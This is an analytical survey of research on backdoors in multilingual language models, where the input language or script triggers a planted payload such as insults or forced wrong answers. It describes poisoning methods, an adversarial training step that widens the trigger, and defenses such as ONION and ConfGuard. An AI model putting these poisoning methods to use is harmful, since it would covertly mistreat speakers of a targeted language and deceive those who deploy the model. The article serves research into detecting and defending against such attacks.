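# Input language and script as backdoor triggers in multilingual language models

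## Backdoors, languages and scripts in a language model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The behaviour that the trigger switches on is called the payload. Without the trigger the model works normally, so a model with a backdoor can pass routine testing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The resulting classifier mislabelled any picture bearing the patch. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and much machine translation, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

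Early text triggers were rare words or fixed sentences. Later ones include grammatical patterns, literary styles and conversation topics, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a single string. The language a person writes in can be such a condition. A model with a language trigger might answer well in English and French but give false or insulting answers to anyone who writes in German. German speakers would activate this trigger whenever they wrote to the model in German, whereas a secret phrase has to be typed by someone who knows it.

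### How a backdoor gets into a model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They pretrain it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor at either stage through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. The attacker puts the trigger into the input of some examples and replaces the proper answers with the payload. When the trigger is a language, the attacker inserts it by translating the request into that language, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *BadLingual*. Training then reduces the model's total error over the clean and altered examples together, and the model can fit both kinds only by learning whatever feature separates them.

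The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, so it depends on which examples are counted in the total. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered 20 per cent of one language's examples in a fine-tuning set that covered twelve languages equally, which was 1.7 per cent of the whole set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch and planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for their smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for their largest. The backdoor worked at both sizes, and an attempt with 100 documents failed, so success in those experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. Their trigger was a fixed phrase, so the 250 figure is not direct evidence about language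 triggers. In any multilingual model, though, poisoned text that looks negligible across the whole corpus may be a large share of the text in a language with little training data.

Two kinds of attacker could plant such a backdoor. The first can only add examples to someone else's training data. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes a third party who contributes a limited number of examples to a fine-tuning set and has no access to the model. He et al. suggest that an attacker could contribute examples through collaborative annotation projects, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy web domains that a published data set still points to and replace their content. This kind of attacker cannot set the length of training, check whether the backdoor worked, or try again.

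The second attacker is the provider, who trains the whole model and releases it. In the attack Wang and colleagues describe, the provider chooses the language of the intended victims, poisons the data, trains the model, and then publishes it or offers it as an online service. The provider can use any poisoning rate and retrain until the result is satisfactory. Users who adapt the model may not remove the backdoor, since NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later fine-tuning and safety training. Li and colleagues add an intermediate attacker, who never touches the main model but distributes a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra weights that users download and merge into a model they already have.

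An experiment under the provider's conditions shows that a model can contain a given backdoor. Testing whether an outsider could plant the same backdoor with a handful of examples requires a separate experiment. The defenses also differ, because a developer worried about outsiders can search the training data, while the customer of a dishonest provider has only the finished model.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and false firing

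Suppose a tester suspects that German questions make a multiple-choice model choose option A regardless of the right answer. The tester gives 200 German and 200 English questions, each with four options and a right answer other than A, to the suspect model and to a comparable baseline model without the backdoor. The counts below are invented.

| | Suspect model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| German questions answered A | 184 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
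| English questions answered A | 6 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| English questions answered correctly | 164 of 200 | 166 of 200 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, here 184 of 200, or 92 per cent. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 164 of 200, or 82 per cent. False firing is when the payload appears without the intended trigger, which happened on 6 English questions, or 3 per cent. The baseline model, which has no backdoor, chose A on 5 per cent of the German questions, so a small part of the 92 per cent would have occurred anyway. The suspect model chose A on only one more English question than the baseline, which is not evidence that the backdoor fires in English.

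The tester left out questions whose right answer is A because an accurate model with no backdoor would also choose A on them. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, such a model would seem to have a backdoor with a success rate near 25 per cent. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) likewise counts only test items whose true label differs from the one the attacker wants.

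Clean accuracy has two meanings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses it for the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. Souly and colleagues, whose trigger made a model change its output language, use it for the share of untriggered outputs in which the model did not change language. The second measure equals 100 per cent minus the false firing rate. The invented model scores 82 per cent by the first definition and 97 per cent by the second, because 194 of its 200 English answers were free of the payload, whether or not they were correct.

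The rate of false firing depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the tester chooses. Triggers made of common words go off by accident, and rare ones are easy for a filter to spot, as Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CL-Attack*. Some studies report both attack success and false triggering. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), which concerns models that describe program code in words, attack success passed 80 per cent while false triggering stayed under 0.1 per cent. A harder test uses inputs that resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues built phrases similar to their trigger and measured how often the model correctly ignored them, which they call near-trigger accuracy. For a German trigger, the natural counterpart is Dutch, since a test on 200 English questions doesn't show how the model responds to a language closer to German.

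### Tokenizers and shared representations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed list, and passes the model a number for each. The list had 49,152 entries in the model that Khilar used most and 151,665 in the largest one tested. In one of Khilar's examples, the tokenizer splits the first word of a short phrase into two tokens, keeps the second word whole and makes the closing colon a separate token.

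Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. Common English words therefore tend to get one token each, while a word from a language that is rare in the sample breaks into many fragments, sometimes single characters or bytes. A Tibetan letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a tokenizer with no entries for Tibetan may spend three tokens on one letter. The input has no language label, so the model has to infer the language from the tokens. This is easy when a language has its own alphabet and harder for German and English, which share an alphabet and many tokens.

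A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding text. In a model trained on many languages, words and sentences with similar meanings tend to end up with similar representations whatever their language, which lets the model apply in Portuguese what it learned mostly in English. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, also see this overlap as the way a backdoor planted in one language reaches others, although the extent of the spread differed widely among the three models they tested. The overlap is never complete, and Wang and colleagues' attack relies on the remaining differences between languages. Several studies cited in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) have also found components inside multilingual models that are specific to particular languages. A backdoor may therefore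 exploit either the similarities or the differences in how a model represents languages.

Languages differ greatly in how much of this a model can learn. High-resource languages such as English, Chinese and German have plentiful text, good software tools and many tests. Low-resource languages have little usable text and few tools or tests. He and colleagues point out that for some low-resource languages only a tiny fraction of the sentences in web-collected data is usable, and that filters designed for high-resource languages do not clean the rest effectively. They infer that malicious examples could enter this data more easily. The inference is reasonable, but their own experiments on open models covered twelve fairly large European and Asian languages, and Li and colleagues list low-resource languages among the cases that nobody has yet verified. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation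 Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites work by Deng and colleagues in which models without a backdoor gave unsafe answers substantially more often in lower-resource languages. Bad behaviour in such a language is therefore weak evidence of a planted trigger until a tester knows how badly an ordinary model behaves in it.

### A language is not a script

A script is a writing system, and one language can use several. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and Uyghur uses an Arabic-based alphabet in China and Cyrillic in Kazakhstan. Different languages can also share a script. The Arabic script is used for Arabic, Persian and Urdu as well as Uyghur, and the Tibetan script is used for both Tibetan and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. People sometimes transliterate, or write a language in letters other than its usual ones, as many Hindi speakers do when they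 type in Latin letters.

The distinction between language and script matters for backdoors. If every poisoned example is in Russian and every clean one in English, the model may come to respond to Cyrillic letters. Bulgarian would then set off the payload, Russian in Latin letters might not, and a test limited to Russian and English would make the language look like a perfect trigger. The toxicity survey makes a similar distinction among prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Translating a request changes its language, while a mixed prompt may combine languages, scripts and transliterated forms. Beniwal and colleagues tested the same short trigger in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and the success rates differed by less than 1 per cent. Their trigger was a token inserted into a sentence, so the result does not cover cases where the whole input changes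 script.

### Four roles for a language

A language can enter a backdoor in four different places.

| Role of the language | What sets off the payload | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | Any input in the chosen language | In the attack of Wang and colleagues, questions in German draw biased answers and questions in other languages draw normal ones |
| The carrier | A separate feature, such as a fixed sentence, in whatever language the user writes | He and colleagues poison data in one or two languages, and the translated trigger sentence then works in others |
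| Part of a mixture | A set combination of languages within one input | Zheng and colleagues use passages whose parts follow a fixed order of languages; text in a single language does not fire the backdoor |
| The effect | A feature unrelated to the choice of language, such as a phrase | In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, a model writing English goes on in German after the trigger |

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a planted behaviour also works in languages the attacker never poisoned. The mixture in the third row is artificial but similar to code-switching, in which bilingual people commonly use two or more languages in one text or conversation. An attacker who wants the backdoor to trigger rarely by accident therefore needs a pattern more elaborate than ordinary mixed speech, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

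The last row is the easiest to misread because it involves three languages. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) study a model in which three Latin words turn English output into French. The trigger is that one short phrase, not Latin text in general. The Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers of this sort during pretraining, have the same design.

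Published work often uses loose labels such as "multilingual" or "cross-lingual" backdoor for more than one of these roles. He and colleagues use "cross-lingual" for transfer, while Zheng and colleagues use it for the mixture and note that transfer is not their subject. Beniwal and colleagues use "the multilingual backdoor" for transfer. Li and colleagues' survey covers the first three rows of the table in a single subsection.

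Results about one role of language in a backdoor do not carry over to another. Transfer succeeds to the extent that the model treats languages alike, whereas a language trigger succeeds to the extent that the model distinguishes them, so success at one is no reason to expect success at the other. Results on small models also differ between roles. Li and colleagues found that transfer failed entirely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but Zheng and colleagues had success rates of at least 92.5 per cent on all three of their tasks with a mixture trigger in a model with 1.5 billion. The tasks and training conditions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Li and colleagues' result does not mean that small models are safe from backdoors involving several languages.

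## The language of the input as the trigger

Most of the evidence on language triggers in the strict sense, where any input in the chosen language activates the payload, comes from one paper. Wang and colleagues posted *BadLingual* in May 2025 and present it as the first study of such a backdoor. The attacker they consider is the model's provider, who needs inputs in the trigger language to activate the payload reliably and the model to stay accurate in all other languages, partly so that other users don't notice the backdoor.

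*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also assumes that the attacker builds the model, and adds the further aims that the backdoor should survive attempts to remove it and that successful removal should make the model lose much of its general ability. Wang and colleagues tested neither, so their results describe the model as the provider ships it, before any customer has retrained it.

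The backdoors had two main payloads. In the bias version, the model answers with a fixed sentence that insults speakers of the trigger language. In the wrong-answer version, it picks option A of a multiple-choice question, whatever the right answer is.

A language trigger lets an attacker target the people who use that language. Wang and colleagues compare it with twelve earlier attacks, whose triggers are characters, words, sentences, styles or instructions, and argue that none of them can single out a group of people. This slightly overstates the difference, because one of the twelve, virtual prompt injection, is triggered by a topic, as Li and colleagues describe it. A topic can also single out a group, such as people who ask about a given religion. A language does so more thoroughly, because people use their language for every topic.

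*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that an attacker who uses the input language as the trigger gives up the secrecy that lets ordinary backdoors escape routine testing. If German triggers the payload 95 per cent of the time, a tester who asks one question in German will probably see it, so the backdoor stays hidden only while nobody tests in German.

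### The training objective

The provider trains on a mixture of clean examples and poisoned ones. Call the clean set C, with inputs x and correct answers y, and the poisoned set P, with inputs x′ in the trigger language and payloads y′. Wang and colleagues write the goal as a sum of two averages, here in slightly simplified notation:

θ* = the θ that minimizes { average over C of L(f(x; θ), y) + average over P of L(f(x′; θ), y′) }

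Here θ is the model's parameters, f(x; θ) is its output on input x, and L is the loss, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Minimizing the first term trains the model to answer clean inputs correctly, and minimizing the second trains it to produce the payload on triggered inputs.

Suppose the clean set contains an English question and the poisoned set contains the same question in German. If a model ignores language and gives probability p to the correct answer and 1 − p to the payload in both cases, its total cross-entropy loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least about 1.39, the value at p = ½. A model that gives the correct answer in English and the payload in German can bring the loss on both examples close to zero. Training therefore favours a rule that depends on language.

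Language is an easy trigger for a model to learn because nearly every word of a German sentence is evidence that the sentence is German, whereas a trigger word appears in one place and the model has to notice it among the other words. Wang and colleagues also conjecture that, because English and the trigger language share few tokens, training on one has little effect on how the model handles the other. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that multilingual models already contain components that encode the output language, so the model doesn't have to learn to tell languages apart from scratch.

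### Results when the attacker knows the task

Wang and colleagues first assumed that the attacker, the model's provider, knows which task the victims will use the model for. The provider poisons training data for that task by machine-translating the chosen examples into the trigger language.

Two of the tasks were sentiment classification on SST-2, which contains 67,000 sentences from film reviews, and topic classification on AGNews, which contains 120,000 news items in four subject classes. The researchers poisoned mBERT, an older multilingual model, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They tested German, French, Arabic, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese separately as triggers. Across all 28 combinations of task, model and language, attack success ranged from 96.2 per cent (Arabic, on AGNews with Llama) to 99.9 per cent (Portuguese, on SST-2 with Llama).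 Accuracy on English text stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The next tasks required the model to write an answer. Wang and colleagues used four base models, pretrained but not fine-tuned for chat, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA tests general knowledge, SIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-e is the easier part of a school science question set. They poisoned 5 per cent of each task's training examples, which for CommonsenseQA means translating roughly 490 of its 9,740 training questions. The triggers were German, French and Italian, and each model received each payload in a separate run. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success over the six runs in each cell.

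| Base model | CommonsenseQA | SIQA | ARC-e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 85.1–96.7% | 74.4–97.3% | 25.5–62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9–98.8% | 76.4–98.3% | 84.0–96.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.5–97.4% | 90.2–98.9% | 71.9–94.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.8–98.1% | 89.8–99.1% | 84.7–92.7% |

Wang and colleagues summarize this attack as having a success rate of over 90 per cent. That holds for 46 of the 72 runs, including 40 of the 48 on CommonsenseQA and SIQA but only 6 of the 24 on ARC-e. GLM-4-9B never came near 90 per cent on ARC-e. Its lowest rate there was 25.5 per cent, with Italian as the trigger and the insult as the payload. With the same trigger and payload it reached 89 per cent on CommonsenseQA, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

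Weak wrong-answer results are harder to interpret than weak bias results. A model without a backdoor would almost never produce the insulting sentence, so even 25 per cent is evidence of a partly working backdoor, but it would sometimes choose option A. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their unpoisoned models choose A in German, French or Italian, or state that they dropped questions whose right answer is A. School science questions usually have four options, so GLM-4-9B's 39.5 per cent for French on ARC-e may be only slightly above the rate at which an unpoisoned model would choose A. This problem hardly affects results above 90 per cent.

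They repeated the experiment with a different insult, in which the model refuses to serve speakers of the trigger language. Attack success passed 90 per cent in 30 of 36 runs, and was again weakest for GLM-4-9B on ARC-e, at 49 to 71 per cent. Llama's figures for French and Italian on SIQA are identical to two decimal places on all three measures, which looks like a copying error.

With Llama on CommonsenseQA, attack success was relatively low when the attacker poisoned 1 per cent of the examples, and poisoning more than 5 per cent barely increased it. A provider can poison 5 per cent of the examples, but an outsider may not be able to.

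Accuracy on English questions moved by several points in both directions, although Wang and colleagues call the loss of normal performance almost negligible. GLM-4-9B scored 85.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA without a backdoor and 77.6 per cent with a German trigger and the insulting payload. Qwen scored 54.8 per cent on SIQA without a backdoor and up to 64.1 per cent with one. GLM-4-9B's eight-point loss would matter to a provider who wanted to avoid suspicion, but the researchers report a single figure for each setting, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the backdoor from ordinary variation between training runs.

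### A German trigger that works on one kind of question

Real users ask chatbots more than CommonsenseQA questions. To test whether the language was the trigger, Wang and colleagues planted the insult in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B using only CommonsenseQA data, then asked the model translated questions from five other datasets. These included PIQA (physical common sense), GSM8K (school math problems) and BoolQ (yes/no questions). The figures are attack success rates.

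| Question set | German trigger | French trigger | Italian trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used for poisoning) | 97.8% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| ARC-e | 69.6% | 74.1% | 72.1% |
| GSM8K | 49.7% | 63.0% | 41.6% |
| SIQA | 17.0% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| BoolQ | 6.4% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| PIQA | 4.6% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

If German alone were the trigger, all the figures in the first column would be close to 98 per cent. The model had learned a narrower trigger, something like German combined with the look of a CommonsenseQA question. Every poisoned example had both properties, so a rule that required both fitted the data as well as a rule that required only German. A tester who checked this model with German yes/no questions would see the payload about once in sixteen tries and might attribute it to another cause.

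Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in sentence style between tasks. Similarity to CommonsenseQA explains part of the ordering, since ARC-e also consists of short multiple-choice knowledge questions. It doesn't explain why mathematics problems set off the payload far more often than SIQA questions, which are multiple-choice common-sense questions and much closer to the poisoned data.

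Some of the numbers also contain measurement errors. For the bias payload, the researchers measured attack success by asking another model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each output was discriminatory. They separately measured exact match, the share of outputs that contained the planted sentence word for word. Every exact match should also count as a success, so attack success should never be the lower figure. For the Italian trigger on SIQA, however, exact match was 13.8 per cent and attack success was 8.0 per cent. The judge must have missed successes amounting to at least 5.8 percentage points. That error is large relative to the 8 per cent figure, though small relative to the gap between 8 and 98.

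### Widening the trigger

Most of *BadLingual* tries to overcome this failure, assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the victims' tasks. Wang and colleagues adapt adversarial training, in which a developer normally searches for slightly altered inputs that make a model go wrong and then trains the model to handle them correctly. Here the attacker treats a normal answer as the mistake. Starting from a model with a backdoor that works on some German sentences, the attacker searches for German sentences on which the model still behaves normally, pairs them with the payload and trains again. These sentences lie just outside the set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so training on them expands that set. With enough repetition, this should produce a backdoor that depends on little besides the input being in German.

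The search adds a short opening to an ordinary conversational sentence and adjusts that opening. Without a constraint, such a search tends to produce gibberish, which would teach the model to respond to gibberish. The researchers therefore penalize perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, to keep the openings closer to real German. The attack was less effective without the penalty, and the researchers suggest that openings in no particular language had weakened the link between German and the payload.

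They compared this method with a simpler one that trained on general conversation in the trigger language without the adversarial openings. The test covered three chat models, three trigger languages and the six question sets, with the insult as the only payload. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the six sets.

| Chat model | Trigger | Simpler training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
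| Llama-3.1-8B | French | 40.5% | 77.9% |
| | German | 51.4% | 55.8% |
| | Italian | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | French | 66.8% | 88.6% |
| | German | 57.0% | 67.8% |
| | Italian | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | French | 16.7% | 24.8% |
| | German | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| | Italian | 13.8% | 38.4% |

The abstract of *BadLingual* reports an average of 37.61 per cent for the simpler method and an improvement of "up to 37.35%" for the new one, which uses adversarial training. The average covers all nine settings, but the improvement is the gain in the best one, French on Llama. On average, adversarial training reaches 49.6 per cent, a gain of 12 points. Seven settings improved and two got worse. In their survey, Li and colleagues say the method maintains high effectiveness on unseen tasks. This description fits French on DeepSeek but not Qwen in any language.

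The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For the German trigger on Llama, adversarial training raised success on BoolQ from 50 to 77 per cent but lowered it on CommonsenseQA from 54 to 47 and on ARC-e from 50 to 42. That model would insult a user writing in German much more often on some kinds of question than on others.

Wang and colleagues offer reasons for the uneven results. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often answered in Chinese when they queried the poisoned versions in other languages, and they suspect that its fine-tuning data were mostly Chinese. On Llama, they found that the best strength for the perplexity penalty differed among French, German and Italian, and that their standard setting suited French. The appendix also lists the French sentences for the adversarial search under Italian and the Italian ones under French. This may be only a layout error,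 but if the experiments used the lists as labelled, the contrast between French and Italian would need another explanation.

Longer training did not solve the problem. With a German trigger on Llama, average success rose to 59.6 per cent as the first stage of training went on, then fell to 54.4. The researchers call this backdoor overfitting, meaning that the model had begun to rely on peculiarities of the training sentences. Splitting the adversarial training into four rounds, with a new search for sentences before each, improved results slightly overall.

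With this method, average English accuracy over the six question sets fell by at most 2.7 points relative to the original chat models. For DeepSeek, it rose slightly with two of the three trigger languages.

### Why a filter for odd words barely helps

Wang and colleagues tested only one defense, ONION, a filter that looks for words that do not belong in a sentence. It removes words one at a time and uses a language model to measure how much more natural the remaining text becomes. Removing a nonsense word that an attacker has inserted makes the text much more natural, so the filter deletes that word before the text reaches the suspect model.

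The researchers applied ONION to poisoned mBERT classifiers and compared three language triggers with three older kinds. On AGNews, the success rate of a fixed-sentence trigger fell from 100 to 77.5 per cent, and that of an inserted-character trigger from 100 to 88.7. The rate for the German trigger fell only from 99.7 to 98.4, the French from 98.9 to 97.8 and the Italian from 98.0 to 94.2. The rate for a trigger based on sentence structure fell about as little, to 97.0 per cent, as expected, because it also adds no out-of-place word.

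No single word in a German sentence is the trigger, so ONION can delete the two or three least natural words and the rest is still German. Deletion weakened the attack more on SST-2, where the texts are short. Success with the Italian trigger fell from 99.1 to 86.7 per cent, below the 93.7 per cent that remained for inserted characters, so Wang and colleagues' claim that language triggers consistently outperformed the others under ONION does not hold for that data set. They also report that ONION reduced clean accuracy more in the models with language triggers, by 2.7 to 3.8 points, and count this as a sign of stealth. It is hard to see why, since the clean test sentences contain no trigger and the loss means only that the filter damaged ordinary English text.

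ONION is a weak test for this kind of backdoor because it looks for out-of-place words, which a language trigger does not have. A defense that monitors the output would be a more informative test. *ConfGuard* (2025), which shares several authors with *BadLingual*, describes one. A model reciting a planted sentence tends to give almost all the probability to a single next token, many tokens in a row, and ConfGuard stops the answer when such a run becomes too long. This check does not depend on the language of the question, so it could in principle catch the fixed insults in *BadLingual*. It would be less suited to detecting a model that gave German speakers subtly wrong answers in varied words. *BadLingual* itself proposes translating every input into English first, but advises against it because translation loses meaning.

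### Whether the attack hits only its target

Wang and colleagues describe the attack as precise, with German speakers receiving the payload and everyone else receiving normal answers. Their evidence for the normal answers covers only people who write in English, because all their clean accuracy figures come from English data. These figures are mostly good, and they would have been much lower if an insult had replaced the answers to a large share of English questions.

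The second piece of evidence is the paper's false rejection rate. The paper defines this in words as the rate at which clean inputs set off the backdoor by accident, but its formula measures the share of clean inputs for which the model's output is in a different language from the input. The two agree when the payload is a German sentence and an English question produces it. If the payload is an insult in English, or option A in English, and a clean English question produces it, the formula records no error even though the backdoor has fired. If the model answers an English question correctly but in German, the formula records an error even though the backdoor has not fired.

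Wang and colleagues report a false trigger rate on English questions of basically zero in all settings, and in 71 of the 72 runs it was 1.8 per cent or less. In the remaining run, with DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA, a German trigger and the insulting payload, it was 40.5 per cent. Accuracy on English questions in that run was 54.6 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the model without a backdoor. If the model had answered two in five English questions with an insult, accuracy should have dropped to around 35 per cent. So either the model answered many English questions correctly but in the wrong language, or one of the figures is a mistake. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

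Neither measure covers French, Dutch or Chinese speakers who use a model with a German trigger. The researchers include a diagram in which these users receive normal answers, but they report no test of this. The training objective gives no reason to expect it either, because the clean examples were in English and the poisoned ones in German. A model triggered by any language other than English would satisfy both terms of the sum as well as one triggered only by German, but it would also show the insult about German speakers to users writing in other non-English languages.

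The training data for the adversarial version do even less to confine the backdoor to the trigger language, because they consist entirely of sentences in that language paired with the payload, with no clean examples in any language. Wang and colleagues left out clean examples on purpose, assuming that the small overlap in tokens would protect English. Their accuracy measurements support this assumption for English, but it is weaker for languages that share more vocabulary with the trigger language, as Spanish does with Italian. They also dropped the false rejection rate for this version, although a check on other languages matters most here because the method is designed to make the backdoor fire on a wider range of inputs.

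Wang and colleagues could have checked without much difficulty whether each backdoor responded only to its own trigger language. In a separate experiment, they used twelve further languages as triggers on Llama, one at a time, and all but Mongolian and Thai reached a success rate of 90 per cent. This gave them twelve poisoned models and twelve translated test sets, but they report results only for each model on its own trigger language. Testing all 144 combinations would have shown whether the triggers were precise, since a precise trigger would have a high success rate on its own language and a rate near zero on the others.

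Even a perfectly precise trigger would not select a population exactly. Many German speakers write to chatbots in English, and people who learned German as a foreign language would receive the insult along with native speakers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for English, where they expect over a billion second-language speakers to make an attack inaccurate, but French also has many second-language speakers. Their estimate of the possible harm has a similar weakness. They multiply 1.14 billion Chinese speakers by an attack success rate of 91.34 per cent and conclude that the backdoor could affect about 1.04 billion people, but the success rate is a share of questions, not of speakers. People who asked the model several questions in Chinese would probably receive the payload at least once, while Chinese speakers who never used the model would not receive it.

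### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of *BadLingual*, and later papers cite it more often than they test it. *BadTemplate* (2026), which describes planting a backdoor through a model's chat template without training, lists it among its references. Li and colleagues devote a paragraph of their 2026 survey to it and repeat its claim that users of other languages remain unaffected. They also note that the selection of trigger languages is limited and that effective defense against language-level triggers is an open problem. Their own multilingual experiments concern cross-lingual transfer, not language triggers.

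## Whether the trigger is the language, the script or a by-product of translation

A model that insults people who write in German but answers English questions normally may have learned any of four rules, only one of which is strictly a language trigger. In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, every poisoned example was machine-translated into the trigger language and every clean example was ordinary English, so the two sets differed in several ways.

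Under the language rule, the payload appears when the input is German, whatever letters the writer uses and whoever or whatever produced the text.

Under the not-English rule, it appears on anything outside the language of the clean examples. The model treats German, Dutch and Swahili alike.

Under the character rule, the backdoor activates when the text contains certain characters or tokens, such as ß or the token for "nicht", or any Cyrillic letter if the trigger language is Russian. A model triggered by umlauts might insult someone who mentions a Mr Müller in an English message, yet answer normally when a German speaker types without them. This rule is hard to distinguish from the language rule when it covers many tokens, because a model that combines evidence from hundreds of German word pieces is in effect recognizing German.

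Under the translation rule, the model produces the payload when the input reads like machine translation, with word order carried over from English, odd word choices or literally translated idioms. Sentences that a German speaker wrote in German would not trigger it.

All four rules fit both the poisoned and the clean examples that Wang and colleagues used, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them, for example between a trigger of "German" and one of "not English". Which rule the model learns depends on which cue it picks up most easily.

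A trigger can also combine cues. The Llama model poisoned with CommonsenseQA questions responded to German mainly when a question resembled its training data. The rules may therefore describe only the language-related part of a trigger.

### Related languages and alternative scripts

The table gives the predictions for some difficult inputs. It assumes that all clean examples are English and that the poisoned ones are machine translations into the trigger language in its usual script. People wrote all the test inputs except the English text that a program translated into German and back.

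| Trigger language in training | Test input | Language rule | Not-English rule | Character rule | Translation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | Fires | Fires | Fires | No |
| German | Dutch | No | Fires | Sometimes | No |
| German | English, translated into German and back | No | No | No | Fires |
| Serbian in Cyrillic | Serbian in Latin letters | Fires | Fires | No | No |
| Serbian in Cyrillic | Russian | No | Fires | Mostly | No |
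| Hindi in Devanagari | Urdu in Arabic script | Unclear | Fires | No | No |
| Hindi in Devanagari | Marathi in Devanagari | No | Fires | Fires | No |
| Uyghur in Arabic script | Uyghur in Latin or Cyrillic letters | Fires | Fires | No | No |
| Uyghur in Arabic script | Persian | No | Fires | Mostly | No |
| Tibetan in Tibetan script | Tibetan in Latin letters | Fires | Fires | No | No |
| Tibetan in Tibetan script | Dzongkha | No | Fires | Fires | No |

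Writing the trigger language in another script tests whether a backdoor responds to the characters or the language. It can't show whether the backdoor responds to that language specifically or to any language other than English, since both rules lead to the payload. Distinguishing those two rules requires a test in a neighbouring language. For example, if a Tibetan trigger also works in Latin letters, the tester still needs to question the same model in Dzongkha.

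Dutch is a hard case because it shares many tokens with German, including whole words such as "alles", but has no ß and few umlauts. A backdoor that relied on shared tokens might activate on some Dutch sentences and not on others, and its average activation rate would look like that of a weak language trigger. Sorting the Dutch sentences by how many tokens they share with the poisoned German text would show whether shared tokens are responsible.

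Hindi and Urdu are also difficult because their everyday grammar and vocabulary are so close that many linguists treat them as two forms of one language, though formal Hindi borrows from Sanskrit and formal Urdu from Persian and Arabic. If a Hindi trigger fires on Urdu, a tester could count that as false firing or as the language rule working correctly. Karne (2026) also points out in *One Language, Two Scripts* that the two scripts have no clean letter-by-letter mapping, so a tester can't change the script while holding everything else constant. A tester can do this in Serbian, because a program can convert Cyrillic to Latin without loss.

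Romanized Tibetan needs two test cases because it is commonly spelled in two ways. Scholars often transliterate it letter by letter, including the silent letters, so a common greeting becomes "bkra shis bde legs". Others write roughly what they hear, "tashi delek". The two spellings break into very different tokens, and a model may have seen little of either. Tests of Uyghur in Latin letters should also include Uzbek, a close relative written in a Latin alphabet, because otherwise testers could mistake a response to Turkic languages in general for a response to Uyghur.

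### Machine translation as a confound

Wang and colleagues used mBART, a multilingual translation model, to translate English question sets for both the poisoned examples and the questions on which they measured attack success. The German questions in training and testing were therefore all translated by mBART, so a model that had learned to recognize mBART's output would have scored as highly as one that had learned to recognize German. The English test questions had not been translated, so a low rate of false triggering on them fits both explanations.

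If the backdoor responds to signs of translation rather than to German itself, German speakers who write their own questions would rarely see the insult, and the success rates above 90 per cent would be a poor guide to how often they do. A tester who relied on machine-translated prompts, the cheapest kind to produce, would find the backdoor but overestimate how many people it affects.

Machine translation leaves marks that readers notice, and more of them in some languages than in others. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite 300 English sentences and translate the results into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers judged whether each sentence kept its meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96.0 per cent of the English sentences without correction, 90.7 per cent of the Russian and 70.7 per cent of the Serbian. The corrections were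 typically one to three words, and the Serbian judges agreed with one another only moderately. mBART is several years older than Claude Opus 4.6, so its translations probably contain more such marks, although nobody appears to have measured this for the data in *BadLingual*.

A pure translation rule is still unlikely, because the signs of translation are subtler and less consistent than the signs of German, and models usually learn the easier cue. A combined rule, which requires text to be German and to read like a translation, is more plausible. It fits the poisoned data just as well, and the CommonsenseQA experiment shows that these models can learn such combinations. The language would then still be the main part of the trigger, but the confound would narrow it.

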